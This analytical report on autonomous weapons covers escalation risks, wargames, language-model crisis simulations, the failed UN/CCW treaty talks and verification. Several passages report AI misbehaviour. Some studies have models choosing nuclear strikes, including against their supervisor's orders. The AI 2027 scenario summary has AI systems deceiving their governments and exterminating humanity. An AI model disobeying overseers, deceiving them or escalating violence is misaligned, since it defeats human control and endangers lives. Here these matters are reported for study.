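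Reliable software would reduce the danger but not remove it. If rival craft meet 100 times a day, and each meeting has a one in 100,000 chance of an unwanted shot, the chance of at least one such shot within a year is about 31 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, although a fault in software shared across a fleet could affect many boats at once. CNAS (2024), in a separate report on such incidents, notes that analysts worry about brittle algorithms, which work in familiar conditions and fail in unfamiliar ones. Although people were supervising them, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

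Real incidents give some reason for calm. When a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American spy plane in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew for 11 days. Incidents with uncrewed craft have usually ended more quietly. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and returned it within a week. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be disproportionate. The United States did not retaliate with force in 2023 when a Russian fighter hit one of its drones over the Black Sea. Uncrewed craft can evidently take attacks that would otherwise kill people. But people chose the response in all these cases, so the cases are weak evidence of what happens when software chooses it.

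### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by RAND, an American research institute, drew on a wargame designed to explore whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast. Yuna Wong, the lead author, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous weapons.

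In the game, the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. The team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong said it was "a different game after that".

The players also switched their weapons to different autonomous settings to show resolve. Such a threat works by giving up control, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Kenneth Payne of King's College London summarises their earlier experiments as suggesting that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. This gives a state reason both to want automation and to fear it, since the threat works only if the state might really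 be unable to call it off.

Uncrewed forces may also be less effective deterrents. The American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have stopped a Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Losing a squadron of uncrewed boats off Taiwan would not create the same pressure to fight. RAND researchers concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, though they added that allies might not see a switch to uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment.

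All this comes from one exploratory game, whose designers had to imagine how future machines would behave. The game shows that such escalation is conceivable, but not how often it would happen. People can also escalate without machines. In a simulation by the Long Term Strategy Group (2014) with only human players, China seized two Japanese islands at night. The United States was reluctant to fight until China launched missile attacks, and then committed itself fully.

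AI had less effect in a larger set of games. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used randomised crisis simulations, run in early 2023, to test how uncertainty about a rival's use of AI changed players' behaviour. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players still tried to combine several kinds of pressure. This does not contradict RAND's finding, because CSIS examined how people make decisions when they think about a rival's AI, while the trouble in RAND's game came from machines acting faster than people could decide.

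In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, through a simulated crisis much like the imagined collision. Chinese militia boats surrounded an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the next move, the president had used the weapon and it had misfired, killing Chinese militia members. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied the crew's level of training. Neither made a detectable difference to the teams' advice, though with about 12 teams for each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If experts do pay so little attention to a weapon's accuracy, better testing alone will not make them more careful about when to switch it on.

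### Language models in simulated crises

Lamparth and colleagues also gave the crisis to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to open fire on Chinese vessels more often. Describing the imaginary players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

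Newer models reason far better, but they are still not reliably restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one and notified only that player, so the opponent could not tell an accident from an attack.

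At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced their violence but never chose any of the eight concession options. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost them all, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75 percent. It ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule had intensified a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

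The set-up encouraged some of this. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Every game ended with a winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

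In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger number of single questions instead of Payne's long games. They asked eight American and Chinese models about 151 situations, varied which country was deciding, and repeated each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose threats between 8 and 22 percent of the time.

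The gap between 95 percent of games and 2 percent of answers is smaller than it looks, because a game runs for many turns and counts toward the 95 percent if either side launches even one nuclear strike. Even so, the two studies suggest that the format, deadline and instructions strongly affect what a model recommends.

The models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five replies agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some replies and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea but 10 percent for the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

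Jensen and colleagues also asked models about arms control. Two of them, GLM and Gemini, refused to cooperate with an agreement about 70 percent of the time. But the original choices did not include conditional cooperation, which is probably the answer a diplomat would give. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions.

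Older and newer studies broadly agree that AI models can escalate conflicts dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, review a 2024 experiment in which five models escalated conflicts between invented countries, sometimes suddenly. They also describe a 2025 successor with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

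None of these experiments reproduces a real command. The software that steers a patrol boat is not a language model and does not weigh credibility or national honour. Language models are more likely to summarise intelligence and draft options for officers, who have their own orders, lawyers and superiors. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models', so they could not say whether the models were rasher than people. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that no data exist to train a model to fight a nuclear war, and that political leaders would still decide whether to start one.

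Simulations are better at finding routes to war than at measuring how likely each one is. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* recommends using them to explore where escalation tends to get out of control, while leaving decisions to people. Bad advice can still do damage before people decide. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. The article does not explain what the report claimed or who caught the error, so the episode remains an allegation, though this kind of accident is plausible.

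### Cheap weapons in other hands

Others besides the great powers will also own autonomous weapons. The Islamic State group dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In June 2024 Yemen's Houthis hit the cargo ship Tutor with an uncrewed boat full of explosives, and the ship sank. People probably steered the quadcopters and the boat, but a small commercial computer running published image-recognition software could do part of the operator's work.

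*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI removes bottlenecks, so one determined person might do what once took a team of experts. This applies more to software than to explosives, which a group must still obtain and learn to handle. A group that wants to kill both civilians and soldiers also doesn't need to tell them apart, so it can manage with much worse software than a law-abiding army.

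A limit among great powers would only partly slow this spread. It could reduce exports and the number of advanced weapons that others capture and copy, but software that is already public would remain available, and armed groups would not sign the agreement. Governments will also want automatic defences against such groups, which is another reason to exempt weapons that only shoot down drones.

The spread of autonomous weapons also creates a danger between the great powers. Suppose unmarked drones strike an American base in Asia. Chinese motors in the wreckage would prove little, because armies on both sides of the war in Ukraine use Chinese parts. In an atmosphere of suspicion, Washington might have hours to decide whether Beijing, another government or an armed group had sent the drones.

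### When machines run the armies and the factories

Some researchers think these dangers are small compared with those that more capable AI could bring. Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race to build AI far more intelligent than people: a rival could build it first, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of the AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, illustrates these risks. In the version where the race continues, the American and Chinese governments each fear falling behind, so they let AI systems run special economic zones full of robot factories, which supply an enormous military build-up. In 2029 the two governments make peace and have their AI systems design a joint successor to uphold the deal. But the systems have been deceiving them, and once robots can do the work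 that people did, the successor wipes out humanity. In the other version, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safe, and people stay in charge.

In the first version of the story, the rivals agree on a limit, but it fails because the humans have entrusted it to machines they cannot check. This is awkward for arms control, although a story is not evidence that any of this will happen.

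Automated factories could cause a war even if every machine worked as intended. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, and in peacetime each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war. One state has a 60 percent chance today and would lose 20 points by fighting, even if it won, so fighting now is worth 60 − 20, or 40 points. If it expects its chance to fall to 50 percent next year, waiting is worth 50 points and it has no reason to attack. But if the rival's new factories will cut its chance to 30 percent, waiting is worth only 30 points, and it does better to attack now. A promise by the rival not to exploit its new strength would solve the problem, but nobody could enforce it. A cap on automated arms production might prevent the war if it kept any sudden drop in a state's expected share smaller than what that state would lose by fighting.

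Rendall and colleagues describe fears of a still larger shift, in which advanced AI could find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might automate its launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership died, is a partial precedent.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence so completely, because the other side would take countermeasures that even a superintelligent machine would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon steal any breakthrough. Sceptics also note that even brilliant designs still have to be procured and produced, which Replicator's shortfall shows can be difficult. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a false belief in a coming breakthrough can make a government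 strike early. They are right about this danger, which also means that exaggerated forecasts of what AI will do can make war more likely.

One proposed substitute for a treaty is sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would disable any rival's AI project that threatened to give that rival dominance. States would not need to trust each other, but a government whose data centres suddenly fail may respond before it knows whether the attack was a warning or the start of a war.

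Limits on weapons would do less against a loss of control. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people mainly with a biological weapon, and the robots matter because they let it manage without human workers. A cap on armed drones would not have saved anyone in the story, but a cap on factories that run without people might have delayed the ending. Governments can also prepare without a rival's consent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a RAND exercise about a robot insurgency in which the participants' priorities included sturdier infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

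## What have states proposed, and why is there no treaty?

In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The next month, the parties to the CCW could not agree to add the word "negotiate" to their mandate. The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The United States and Russia had voted against the October resolution, and China had abstained.

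### What each government wants

Most states, including the United States, accept that a text should prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They disagree over whether the prohibitions should cover anything the law of war does not already forbid. In 2023 the United States and six allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, submitted draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, which are already illegal to use. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further, because a weapon that attacks only enemy soldiers can be lawful today.

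American diplomats argue that existing law is sufficient and that governments mainly need to work out how to apply it. They also make a humanitarian case for the technology, pointing out in a 2018 paper that a munition able to recognise its target or deactivate itself may harm fewer civilians than one that can do neither. By September 2026, Washington favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and a senior diplomat thought its position had hardened over the previous six months (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). American diplomats had formally approached at least six countries for support.

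The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript, records the positions governments set out at a preparatory meeting on 8 September 2026. The American delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Meanwhile, governments could voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons, which the delegate called a useful confidence-building measure in itself.

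Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any new restriction and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He agreed that humans must control them, but wanted each state to decide how. If each state defines the rule for itself, the rule restricts nobody, and a rival could never show that Russia had broken it. Russia nevertheless wants the expert group to keep meeting, and it opposes moving the discussion to any other forum.

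India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and its ambassador told the meeting that states live in "different security realities". He asked for enough time to deliberate, warned against stigmatising new technology, and opposed parallel rules elsewhere. Israel praised the CCW and stressed that the experts' work did not prejudge the outcome. It has argued for years that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Turkey, a major drone exporter, had told the expert group a few days earlier that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. According to the UN transcript, the Turkish delegate added that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

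Britain wants the work to continue in the CCW under a mandate with broad support, and has reservations about committing to a binding treaty. France and Germany favour a ban on weapons entirely outside human control, combined with rules for other weapons with autonomous functions.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Ireland and New Zealand are among the states pressing for a binding protocol, meaning a separate treaty attached to the CCW. Austria argued in September that without one, each government would interpret the law in its own way. Mexico wanted the law to move as fast as the technology. Brazil had called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria had made a similar call for the African parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, a narrow majority.

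### How China can favour a ban

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it was willing to negotiate a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed this, but China explained that the ban would not cover developing or producing the weapons. In its working paper that year, China also defined them by five characteristics, including being impossible to stop and killing indiscriminately.

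Because the ban would apparently cover only weapons with all five characteristics, an engineer could exempt a weapon by removing any one of them. A swarm built to hunt ships in the Taiwan Strait, for example, would be exempt if it had a working stop command. In 2022 China submitted another paper that called weapons with the five characteristics "unacceptable" and described a second category of "acceptable" weapons, which could be highly autonomous if people kept them under control and could suspend them at any time.

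China would therefore give up nothing it is known to be building. It could present itself as more willing than the United States to accept a ban, and because the ban would cover only use, it could keep a stockpile in case a rival broke the rule. The proposal may still be sincere, given the Communist Party's insistence on controlling its armed forces. But it would do little to ease the security dilemma, because American planners worry about the weapons China could use on the first day of a war, and a ban on use would let China keep them.

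In September 2026, China joined the consensus on the expert group's much wider definition, which covers any weapon that can select targets within a class. This was a limited concession, because the chair called the definition a working one and it sets out which weapons the text covers, not which ones a treaty would ban. China could still argue in later talks that only weapons with its five characteristics should be banned.

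China's delegate committed to very little that month, asking only for a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus. French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described the country's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, but no country can veto them, so the votes show where governments stand when they cannot block the result. The table lists votes in the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament resolutions before the Assembly's final vote.

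| Year | For / against / abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 / 5 / 8 | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | 161 / 3 / 13 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 / 5 / 8 | Against | Against | Abstained | Not among those against |
| 2026 | 163 / 5 / 9 | Against | Against | Abstained | Not among those against |

The United States changed sides after President Trump returned to office, while India moved away from outright opposition. Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the other three votes against in 2026.

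The resolutions also became more demanding, so the votes are an imperfect measure of changing opinion. In 2023 the Assembly called for urgent action on the risks and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York, and by 2026 it was asking for negotiations. A vote for the first resolution committed a government to very little. The United States voted for it, but according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, Amnesty International still counted the country among those that preferred national guidelines or existing law, along with Russia, China and India.

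### Promises outside the treaty talks

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their service. They also promise safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states, most of them American allies or partners, have endorsed it, but Russia, China and India have not.

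The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the version it opened for endorsement in November 2023. The remaining text covers mostly the same topics as the Pentagon's own rules, so the United States had little to change in its own policy.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states endorsed a general call to action, including both the United States and China. The hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which included human control over nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states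 signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

The summits lost the support of both powers within three years, even though none of these texts was binding. Fear of legal obligation therefore cannot be the only obstacle in Geneva. A government may also refuse a declaration because it does not want a rival or the press to quote it against them later.

### From informal talks to a draft

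According to Digital Watch, the parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. In 2016 they created the formal expert group, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles. Among these are that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that governments should assess risks when they design and test such weapons. Another is that rules should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

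Everyone could accept the principles because they left open how much control a person must have. At the CCW review conference in December 2021, supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate. Russia, the United States and others opposed it, and the conference merely allowed the experts to continue without a concrete goal, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The American delegation said even then that it preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

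In November 2023 the parties agreed on instructions for the experts by leaving the goal vague. They asked them to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Austria could read this as preparation for a treaty and the United States as preparation for guidelines.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, then held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. He kept revising a single draft, the rolling text, instead of letting each government promote its own. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with a reminder that no part had reached consensus until the whole text had. This encouraged delegates to explore compromises without committing themselves, but it also meant that any government could reopen any sentence on the last day.

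### What went missing in September

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. That Thursday, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft from which he had removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations objected to the word "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Switzerland called what remained the minimum it could accept and warned that further cuts would endanger the whole package.

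The American delegate thought the draft balanced most interests well, but he wanted it to state the law accurately and not present anything as a legal principle that was not already one. The concern was reasonable because governments are parties to different treaties, but it also gave the United States grounds to challenge every safeguard that went beyond existing law.

More cuts followed on Friday. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to a Washington Post account relayed by the Indian news agency IANS. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The United Nations had switched off its cameras, and officials had asked civil society observers to leave. The group adopted its report by consensus that evening.

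The table compares the drafts going into the final session with the text adopted on 4 September.

| Subject | Before the final session | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Targets identified by AI | A person must review them before an attack | Removed, according to the Post |
| Predictable and reliable weapons | Included | Removed |
| Explainable and traceable decisions | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
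| Design and development | Included | Removed |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Included | Left for later talks |
| Applicable law | International law in general | International humanitarian law |
| Control and human judgement | Needed to comply with the law | Kept |
| Accountability | Stays with people | Kept |

There is good evidence for most of these changes. *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, listed most of the deletions within days. Delegates from Brazil, Norway, Ireland, Mexico and Cuba confirmed at the preparatory meeting that provisions on predictability or traceability had been removed. The claim about human review of targets is less certain, because it rests on the Post's documents and three unnamed people. However, Panama publicly regretted that the text lacked guidance on applying human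 control in practice, which is consistent with the Post's account.

It is also fairly clear that Russia and the United States wanted the changes. Austria blamed only "a few delegations", but Human Rights Watch named the two countries, and Le Poidevin's diplomatic sources had said before the vote that they were proposing late deletions. The wording on reliability was already contentious, though. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that in January 2026 some participants found previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability missing from the draft. Ireland says this language was in the chair's text of 5 June, so it must have been restored and then removed again. Brazil's claim that every earlier version had contained it therefore seems to be wrong.

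The United States objects to the word "reliable" even though Pentagon reviewers already have to check that autonomous weapons work as intended. Washington can change that requirement by itself, and is already rewriting the directive that contains it, whereas an international text would give other governments a standard by which to judge American weapons.

Narrowing the text to international humanitarian law also matters because that law applies only in armed conflict. Police use of an autonomous weapon against a crowd in peacetime would fall under human rights law, which the new wording leaves out.

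The remaining text still covered more than the group had ever agreed on before. Governments agreed on a description of the weapon, measures to reduce bias in the software, and a requirement that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The report is not binding, and its critics can reintroduce the points they lost. Norway wanted negotiators to settle the missing points, while the United States listed legal reviews of modified weapons among the subjects that needed more time.

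### Six days in November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations also asked for a one-year mandate to write a protocol. The United States proposed a five-year timeline.

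Before anyone could discuss this, Russia objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, taking part in the debate. Without consensus on their role, the conference could not adopt its agenda. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. Russia's representative promised the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, "full, positive and constructive support".

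The objection was predictable, since Reaching Critical Will reported a similar one in 2024, when Russia wanted each organisation to speak only once, informally, after states had finished. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), Russia accepted observers at the preparatory meeting on 7 September 2026 on condition that they kept to their specialities and accused no government. Its delegate said this would set no precedent for November.

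Delegates spent most of the week in closed informal sessions, so Russia largely got its way on observers even though it had not won the argument. The conference also failed to carry out its regular review of how states were implementing the CCW's existing rules. On Thursday the Russian delegation demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

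By Friday night, a possible compromise was circulating that would start negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with room to develop further rules where appropriate. According to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, one diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

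The parties agreed on a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to Thöni, some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The group can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports.

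The choice of verb matters less than one would expect from the fight over it. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later its work became a binding treaty. But the Assembly had specified a convention from the start, while the CCW parties specified only an "instrument", which could be a set of guidelines. In 2023 the experts were asked for a list of elements of an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument itself. They also have a deadline, though there is no penalty for missing it.

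Russia received most of the blame. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately and had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a consensus text. The American delegation mentioned that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control that same week, but declined to accept a binding treaty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told ZDFheute's *Killerroboter* that he thought some governments were hiding behind Russia.

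He was probably right. If Russia had stayed silent, the conference might have agreed to negotiate a framework protocol that restated existing law. It still would not have agreed to negotiate a binding treaty with new prohibitions, because the United States and Israel also opposed that.

### Where France and Germany stood

Accounts of the conference differ on the positions of France and Germany. RBC-Ukraine, also relaying the Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opposing a new binding law. Yet the same article reports that European countries supported a new protocol or were ready to.

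France told the September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but that it would work towards whatever all delegations could accept. In November it sought support for a text combining binding and non-binding parts. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the German Foreign Office told the technology site heise it was ready to join negotiations on a binding CCW protocol, provided that the protocol could win consensus, and that it did not rule out supporting a different mandate. During the conference, the German delegation made clear that it would accept less rather than block agreement.

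So neither country opposed a binding protocol or insisted on one. Both cared more about including the major military powers in an agreement than about the strength of its text. The Guardian may have mistaken their willingness to accept a non-binding agreement for a preference for one.

### What consensus does to a text

Consensus gives each government a veto and also determines who has to make concessions. Suppose delegates rate possible agreements from 0, which adds nothing to existing law, to 10, a strict ban with inspections. In this example, Russia would accept anything up to 2, the United States anything up to 3 and France anything up to 7. Austria wants a 9 but would settle for a 1, because it thinks a weak text is better than none. Only a text rated between 1 and 2 can pass. If Austria instead refuses anything below 4, no text can pass, which suits Russia.

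Governments that want rules therefore make most of the concessions, since they lose more if the talks fail than governments that like things as they are and can wait. This helps explain why so many delegations in September praised a report they also called inadequate, and why agreement required larger concessions on the last night, when there was no time left to look for another compromise.

The rule also protects the governments whose weapons matter most, and they might not attend without it. Japan and South Korea both stressed the value of keeping the major powers in the talks. Once Russia and the United States have accepted a text, even a weak one, their rivals can hold them to it. The September text commits neither government to much, but both have now agreed that lawful use requires human judgement and control.

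The CCW can still make law. According to RBC-Ukraine, it has not adopted a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, but in 2003 its parties agreed to a binding protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. That protocol was easier to accept than limits on a weapon that armies want, because armies did not rely on unexploded shells to win wars.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could let one pass and not join. The governments that block a protocol seem to fear its indirect effects. India worries about stigma. Turkey insisted in September that its agreement to the text did not mean the text reflected customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A widely accepted protocol could also make parliaments and allies reluctant to buy or host the weapons.

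Panama suggested another route within the CCW. Under Article 8, a majority of parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and the 66 that Stop Killer Robots counted would be enough. But the article requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the original convention, which in practice has meant by consensus, so any party could still block a protocol.

### A treaty without the great powers

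Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one by majority vote, either in the General Assembly or at their own conference, as governments did for landmines in 1997. They would not have to weaken it for Russia, and states outside the CCW could take part. Egypt has never ratified the CCW, and its delegates shouted at Thöni on the last day because the conference had shut several non-members out of the talks. Negotiations could also be quick. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Magnus Lovold of Lex International, a fund that supports humanitarian law, warned of losing the issue in a long consensus process, according to Blick's *«Killerroboter»-Konferenz endet mit Minimalkonsens*.

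The objection to such a treaty is that it would be of little use if dozens of countries without autonomous weapons adopted it and the countries developing them did not. Diplomats said this about a ban in 2021, and Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, made the same argument in September 2026. South Africa wants negotiations but cautioned against moving them to another forum, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. The Philippines answered that autonomous weapons concern everyone and should not be left mainly to the great military powers.

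Two earlier treaties suggest what might happen. In 2017 a majority of states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 was more successful. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. China abstained but joined in 2020. However, that treaty regulates arms exports and lets each government judge its own sales, so joining restricted China much less than giving up a weapon would.

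A treaty among willing states could still affect the great powers through their allies, though unequally. The Philippines supports negotiations, lies close to Taiwan and lets American forces use some of its bases. If it joined a ban, it might have to refuse to host certain American weapons. China and Russia depend far less on foreign bases, so the treaty would hamper American planners most and give Washington another reason to oppose it. Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine, which all fear Russia, abstained on the 2024 UN resolution and might well stay out of a treaty.

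A strong treaty could benefit civilians in the countries that joined, even if the great powers stayed out. It could forbid those countries' armies and police from using autonomous weapons that target people, and make it harder for arms companies to sell such weapons there. It would do little to ease the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, because none of them would be bound and each could still cite the others as a reason to develop these weapons.

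Threatening such a treaty may help its supporters more than concluding one. Suppose, in the example above, that the United States would accept a 5 in the CCW to keep its allies from signing a strict treaty. The CCW text still could not go above 2 unless Russia also changed its mind, and Russia has few allies whose signatures would worry it. The threat would work only if Washington then pressed Moscow, or if enough governments were prepared to go ahead without Russia when the mandate runs out in 2028.

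## Could anyone check that a limit was being kept?

Inspectors can count warships and missile launchers, but nobody has found a way to confirm that a drone cannot choose its own targets. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, noted that converting one into the other might only require changing a setting or installing a program. Both want a ban on autonomous weapons, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

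A ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be much easier to check, because bomb bays, gun mounts and attachment points under the wings are visible from outside. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer such a ban, but about 40 countries already own armed uncrewed aircraft and he does not expect them to give these up soon. He also quotes an American national commission on AI, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended research to change that. He warns that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting agreements they disliked for other reasons, but the software problem would remain even if every government were sincere.

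### What inspecting 59 drones would show

Suppose an agreement allows remotely piloted drones but bans software that lets them search for targets on their own, and one army has secretly installed such software on 5 percent of a large stock. A drone picked at random obeys the rule with probability 0.95, so 59 drones picked at random all obey it with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Inspectors who examine 59 drones therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The number they need to examine is almost the same for a stock of 100,000 as for one of 10,000. If only 1 percent of the drones break the rule, inspectors need to examine 299 to have the same chance.

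These numbers hold only if inspectors can pick from the whole stock and always recognise the banned software. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to check 119 drones instead of 59. The sample would also miss any drones in a warehouse that the army never declared.

Even a perfect inspection shows only what software the drones have that day. An army can install the banned software the next morning, or keep it on a server until a war begins. If it waits for a war, inspecting every drone beforehand would find no violation.

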